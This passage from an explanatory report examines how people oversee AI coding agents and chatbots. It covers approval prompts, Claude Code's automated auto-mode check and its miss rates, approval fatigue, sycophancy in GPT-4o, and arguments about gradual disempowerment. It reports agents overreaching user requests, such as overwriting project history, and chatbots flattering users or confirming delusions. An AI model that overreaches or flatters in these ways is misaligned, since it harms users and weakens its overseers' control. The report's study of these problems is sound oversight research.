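Clover is recent and tests people's choices directly, but its errors were artificial, and the students were beginners working on one problem. Evidence from real projects is broader but less precise. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which duplicated code and churn (code that is soon rewritten or removed) increased as developers used more AI. They also cite a 2025 Google Cloud survey in which AI use was associated with 5% more software delivered and 10% more instability in what teams delivered. Neither source establishes that AI caused these problems, and both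 cover many kinds of AI use, so they can't show how often the problems began with someone accepting a completion.

Older security research often tested the model without a programmer. Nettur and colleagues describe one such study, in which Pearce and colleagues evaluated the code Copilot generated in 89 scenarios covering 25 known types of weakness. Such a test measures the flaws in the code an assistant suggests. How many of those flaws reach a finished product also depends on what programmers reject or fix and what their colleagues catch in review.

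Security flaws are a particular problem for measures based on persistence. Nettur and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a password directly into the code, where anyone who can read the file can find it. The program runs normally, so the programmer has no immediate reason to change the line. The line is still there after ten minutes, so it would count as a success under GitHub's retained-characters measure and, if Lightspeed had produced it, under the strong acceptance rate.

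### From completions to agents

By late 2026, much programming had moved from completing lines to directing agents, which can plan a task, edit many files and run the result. The strongest agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Cursor built its version 2.0 interface and its first coding model for working with agents. But GitHub still called completion the most widely used Copilot feature when it announced the model with more retained characters.

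Acceptance rates for completion now cover a different part of the work. Developers at ZoomInfo found Copilot particularly useful for unit tests and boilerplate, the repetitive code that many programs need. If they hand those jobs to an agent, the code they still type will be less predictable. Their acceptance rate could then fall even if the completion model has improved, so comparing rates from 2022 and 2026 would be a poor way to judge either the models or the people.

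An agent's work also has no natural unit to count. If it changes 40 files, the software can present the changes as one decision or 40. If each file counts as a decision, a programmer who glances at the list and accepts everything has a rate of 100%, while one who reads each file and rejects only the one that removes a security check has a rate of 97.5%, even though that rejection may be the most valuable decision either of them makes.

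Persistence also becomes harder to interpret when an agent writes the code. A programmer who deletes a suggested line has usually decided against it. But an agent may rewrite its own code several times before anyone looks at it, so a line can disappear without anyone rejecting it. A line can also stay for months because nobody has opened the file.

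## Approval prompts and default settings in coding agents

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Each answer is a yes-or-no decision about the agent's work, and the software can count it. But a programmer may approve every step without ever opening the files the agent changed.

### Approving a command, approving a plan or leaving it to a check

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project's old tests, and the agent prepares a command to delete a folder that looks unused. Before running the command, the software shows it to the programmer and asks whether to go ahead. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the programmer can agree, refuse, or agree and tell the software not to ask again, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

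To answer an approval prompt well, the programmer has to work out what the command will do and whether they want that, but the prompt often gives them little information. Wang, Li and Tian, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command text, which is among the least informative ways to present an action. Technical users can usually judge such a line, but others typically can't.

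An agent that plans first reads the code, lists the steps it proposes and waits for approval. The programmer can see the purpose of a step, such as deleting a folder, and object before the edits begin, but the plan may not show the exact commands that will follow.

The third option is to have software review actions in place of the user, as a second model does in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, and that the second model checks riskier actions such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

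### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many people approve commands by reflex and look at plans more critically.

The 97% doesn't establish this, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the company's automated check blocked only 0.4%.

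The gap between commands and plans is also less telling than it looks, because a plan contains many steps and one bad step is enough to reject it. If someone objects to 3% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, the chance that they object to at least one step in a plan of 16 is:

1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39

The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real steps are not independent and plans vary in length, so this shows only that the gap could exist without closer attention.

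Users may also see a plan because they had already decided to review the approach and switched to plan mode. A rejected plan may need only a small revision, whereas refusing a command is a clumsy way to object to an approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out the whole approach. Until permission systems allow this, some objections to an agent's approach will show up as rejected plans but never as refused commands.

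A fair comparison would plant the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a prompt to approve a command for others. Asking people about bigger decisions doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 data analysts followed a coding agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

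### One dangerous command among routine ones

A high approval rate matters only if people also approve commands they should refuse. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

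Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the other figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
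| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check for each command would have stopped 943. Adding the tester raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone has to answer every prompt in every session.

Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed apparently tended to look harmless to testers too.

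Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's detection rate stayed level. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who saw the dangerous command late were less careful from the start.

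Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving commands in earlier work with agents, struggled to understand the commands, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, the false alarm rate needed for a signal detection analysis. Without it, the fall from 17% to 5% has two possible explanations. Testers may have needed more evidence of danger before interrupting their work, in which case they should also have refused fewer safe commands. Or they may have stopped reading, and so could no longer tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

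### What happens in real sessions

The planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves. In real work, whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for, which is harder for an automated check to judge. In March 2026, Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

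In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The study may underestimate what attentive programmers would catch in their own projects, because they know what they meant by a request and the paid testers didn't have this advantage. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

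The 17% miss rate also reflects a choice about how often to interrupt. The check begins with a quick filter, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocks:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With "dangerous" as the yes answer, the formulas for d' and c give a sensitivity of about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 with the second stage added. The evidence threshold also rises, from about −0.1 to 0.8. The full check is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, but it also requires more evidence before it blocks anything. A company that replaces the user's approval with a check like this therefore also sets the evidence threshold for the user.

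Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A grading model could also misjudge what a user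 had wanted for the same reasons as the check.

### How the default changed

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated check in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to turn on. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* for 9to5Mac. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through other cloud companies still had to opt in.

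The change soon spread. By late September, according to Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, a new version of the software had made auto mode the general default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. (In Claude Code's settings files, manual approval still goes by the name "default".)

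Anthropic's announcements include examples from customers but not the number of users who kept the new default. Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 sessions since December and used auto mode for his daily work. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, but it is the default there too. These examples don't show what ordinary users do when the setting changes.

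Many users had abandoned the old default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Manual approval was an unusual default because keeping it meant answering a prompt every few steps. Keeping Anthropic's auto mode takes no effort, while switching back to manual approval brings back the prompts. Even if 95% of users kept auto mode, that wouldn't show that they had considered how well it checks the agent's actions.

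OpenAI built a similar check for Codex, its coding agent, but did not at first make it the default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. A guide from May 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, lists the user as the default reviewer of such requests. Comparing how many users of each product relied on the check that spring and summer could give a rough idea of the default's effect, although the products also differ in their models and users.

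### Whether fewer or clearer prompts would help

Auto mode may have replaced human approvals that involved no real judgment. Or people may have been able to judge commands well until constant prompts tired them out, in which case fewer and better prompts might have preserved their judgment. Anthropic's figures don't show which is true, because the company compared its existing prompts with an automated check, not with improved prompts.

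Programmers' accounts suggest that they check risky-looking requests more carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of the survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

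That is probably not enough protection, since Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in seven. The survey relies on self-reported habits, and its respondents may be more careful than most because Salerno and colleagues recruited many of them through professional contacts and online communities about AI agents.

Approval prompts can fail even when someone is willing to read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or ineffective user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. People rarely report refusing a bad command, so the reports can't show how often review works.

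*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest independent test of fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

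In one study, showing people fewer and more relevant approval prompts did not make them refuse more of the unnecessary actions. The first group was prompted about all 18 actions, seven of which went further than necessary. For the second group, a model automatically approved eight necessary actions, so people were prompted about only the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. Unnecessary actions therefore made up 70% of the second group's prompts and 39% of the first group's. The second group approved 46.1% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group.

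A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why this rate was so high. The prompts covered only the actions each person had chosen to be asked about, so the groups were not answering the same questions. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control, even though the third blocked the fewest unnecessary actions overall.

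These results are evidence against simply reducing the number of prompts, at least over a short session. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of fewer prompts that would appear after a full day's work.

The results are more encouraging about clearer prompts. In Yan's study, which described each action in plain language, including any amount of money or recipient, people asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the unnecessary ones. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The participants, actions and number of prompts also differed between the two studies, so wording alone can't explain the difference. But a prompt such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" at least lets a person consider whether they want that to happen without first deciphering a command.

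Users may also change when they check an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action.

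The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer supervision. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a command when prompted, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, unresponsive or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, is another reason to be cautious about concluding that users supervised more closely.

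On this evidence, Anthropic's new default took away little protection from people who were already approving raw commands without reading them, but it may be a loss for the minority who did read them. An experiment could test whether better prompts would have kept more people reading. Programmers working on their own projects would see the same dangerous actions, either as raw commands or as plain descriptions of their effects. They would be asked to approve either every action or only those the automated check flagged as doubtful. If they still approved most of the clearly described dangerous actions when prompts were rare, fatigue and unreadable commands would not fully explain the problem.

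## What users reward and what companies choose to build

A design that protects users' judgment in an experiment does little good if companies don't ship it or users switch it off. Both outcomes depend partly on what users like, and users often like an assistant that decides for them. By the time Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, about half of its active command-line users had already written rules to get around the approval prompts.

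### What people ask a chatbot to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

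Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, against their own values. Or the person might be short of time, ask the AI to write a public comment, and submit one that does not express their position.

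Deferring to an AI or losing a skill does not count as disempowerment in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this definition.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a user values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe:

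| Type of potential | A severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

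Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In the conversations about actions, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives, sometimes with instructions on when to send them. Users had usually asked for this, with questions such as "what should I say?" Removing grey suggestions or changing a default would not stop someone who opens a chat window to hand over a decision.

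### Why potential is not proven harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the AI's position to a doctor's. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their illness. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who sends a message Claude wrote may have said exactly what they wanted to say.

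Signs of actual distortion were less common. The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgments. Some users regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The percentages may be too low, because people who regret a message seldom return to the chat to say so, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them.

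Errors in the ratings could also make the figures too high. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure treats "severe" and "moderate" as a match. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

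### A rise over time, and high ratings

The researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at release, so the new models alone can't explain it. A shift towards personal subjects alone can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within the highest-risk subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or users may have rated fewer technical conversations as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, leaving personal ones as a larger share of the sample. In that case, the rate could have risen without any change in how Claude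 treated people.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, across all three types. When distortion had actually occurred, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, but those in which they had acted or judged against their own values were rated well below it. Users apparently rated Claude lower for things they regretted, but not for errors they hadn't noticed.

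These ratings don't show that users would reject a more careful reply, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated one. Someone who asks for a message and gets it has an obvious reason to be pleased. The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues did include a comparison, and people trusted the flattering model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

User approval can affect later models through a preference model, a program that guides training by predicting which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a decision, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the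 preference model did not amplify users' apparent taste for such replies, but it did not make them less common either.

### How ratings changed a product

User ratings probably made one version of GPT-4o worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

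Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are part of the interface, and they record how a user feels before anyone knows whether the advice was good. A company that trains on those clicks lets the interface shape the model's configured behaviour. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

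Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarised. The newer GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, asked whether making the chatbot safer would undermine OpenAI's growth.

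More recent tests suggest the problem is not confined to one company. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that models scored relatively low on preserving users' autonomy and on leaving them to do their own planning. The models often encouraged healthy coping, but did poorly on some tests of whether they avoided prolonging the conversation or claiming to understand the user as nobody else could. The benchmark tested models through developer APIs, so it did not cover the learning modes in some consumer products.

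### Why a company might drop a step that works

Flattery can win users directly, while steps that make people think tend to require more effort from them. For example, the students who revised essays with margin comments found the work more demanding than with a chat window. In a business, that extra effort also costs money.

Suppose an insurer's staff need two minutes to approve an AI's decision on a claim, and ten if they must first write down their own. At £30 an hour, the extra eight minutes cost £4 per claim. If writing down their own decision first prevents one mistake in every 100 claims, the step pays for itself only if the average mistake costs the insurer more than £400. But when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, much of the cost falls on the customer. So the insurer could save money by dropping the step even if it prevents more harm than it costs.

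A better model would give the insurer even less reason to pay for the step, even if the interface protected judgment as well as before. If the AI is wrong so rarely that the step prevents one mistake in 1,000 claims, the average mistake would have to cost the insurer more than £4,000 for the step to be worth paying for.

### From human-AI teams to AI alone

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures like these could eventually cause humanity to lose its influence over its own future. Their argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capability or on AI that seeks power.

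It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now give people much of what they want, for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them implicitly "aligned" with human interests. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them.

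If AI does most of the work people are now paid to do, people will have less influence as both citizens and consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, and people who no longer earn wages have less power as consumers. These losses reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently unable to control resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

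Competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions, because those that insist on strict human oversight would be slower than their rivals and might eventually go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues see an early form of AI influence on culture in tools that suggest phrasings, which subtly guide what people create.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI that works alone. If these teams outperform unaided people but their work systematically departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally in charge.

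One consultancy might write its own responses to councils' plans to close streets to cars, while another edits AI drafts and produces five times as many. If the drafts tend to mention shop closures and overlook air quality, councils will hear more about shops, even though a person approved every response. The slower consultancy may also lose its clients.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a similar change in one person's relationship with an AI. It argues that a system that can only give advice gains the power to act as its user stops second-guessing it. A company's pre-launch check that no single answer could do much harm would miss the influence the answers gain as the user comes to rely on them.

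Some experiments support the early steps of the argument. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were right less often than the stronger AI would have been alone, and Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands that its automated check had missed. A manager who looked only at these numbers would have a reason to remove the person, but the numbers don't measure the person's other contributions, such as knowing what a client wants or taking responsibility for a mistake.

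The later steps are a forecast that no experiment lasting an hour or a month can test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that competition will overcome attempts to preserve a role for people, which is not inevitable. For example, regulators require all airlines to keep two pilots in the cockpit of large passenger jets, so no airline loses business by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies may use their growing wealth to weaken such rules.

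### Who can change the defaults

A few companies set the defaults for hundreds of millions of people, so a bad default is dangerous but also quick to fix. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on a Friday, changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on February 13, 2026, despite protests from users who found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. This suggests that a company can withdraw an agreeable model without losing most of its users. But the newer model was already the default, so the 0.1% includes only people who deliberately chose the old one. Many others may also have preferred it.

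The retirement is also only indirect evidence about friction, because a less flattering chatbot takes no more effort to use. A company could test friction directly by giving some new customers a version that asks for their answer before showing its own. It could then compare how many customers in each group stay for six months and how many planted errors they catch. If the customers who had to answer first caught more errors and were just as likely to stay, the company would have little commercial reason to leave out that step.

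Some users do value control. Anthropic at first left manual approval as the default for Claude Code's Enterprise customers, perhaps because large organisations wanted to make that decision themselves. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore and found that they consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of directing their own lives. If people stay with an assistant for that reason, a company could profit by supporting their judgment.

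But feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a design protects judgment, as the interviews with reactive writers showed. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the chat window gives an illusion of control. Users can type anything, but they usually get one answer, with little sign that it is open to debate. A search engine instead returns a list of pages to compare. A company that sold an assistant by making users feel in control could therefore satisfy them without improving their decisions.

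Companies can also make a more demanding design optional, as some do with learning modes. This lets them serve people who want to think for themselves without slowing down everyone else. But research on defaults suggests that many people will never turn on such a mode, including some who would benefit from it.

### What EU law requires

Rules that apply to every competitor can make a protective design less costly to keep. The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation in Article 5 and automation bias in Article 14.

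Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

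Few of the assistants in the writing experiments would clearly meet all these conditions. A hidden instruction to favour one side might count as deceptive, but a half-point shift in a survey answer is not in itself a harmful change in behaviour. An unintended slant would be even harder to bring under the ban. A year after the ban took effect, authorities had not announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the lack of action is little evidence of how strictly authorities will apply the ban.

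The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The requirement covers only high-risk systems, such as many of those that employers use to select job applicants. An ordinary writing assistant or coding agent would not usually qualify.

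An amending law has postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Making users aware of automation bias may not help much, since warnings failed in the writing experiments. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The duty to build a suitable interface could do more, but only if regulators and standards bodies define a suitable interface and test whether people using it catch errors.

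Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule adds friction that competitors can't avoid. But both people start from the match the system has proposed, so it could mislead them both.
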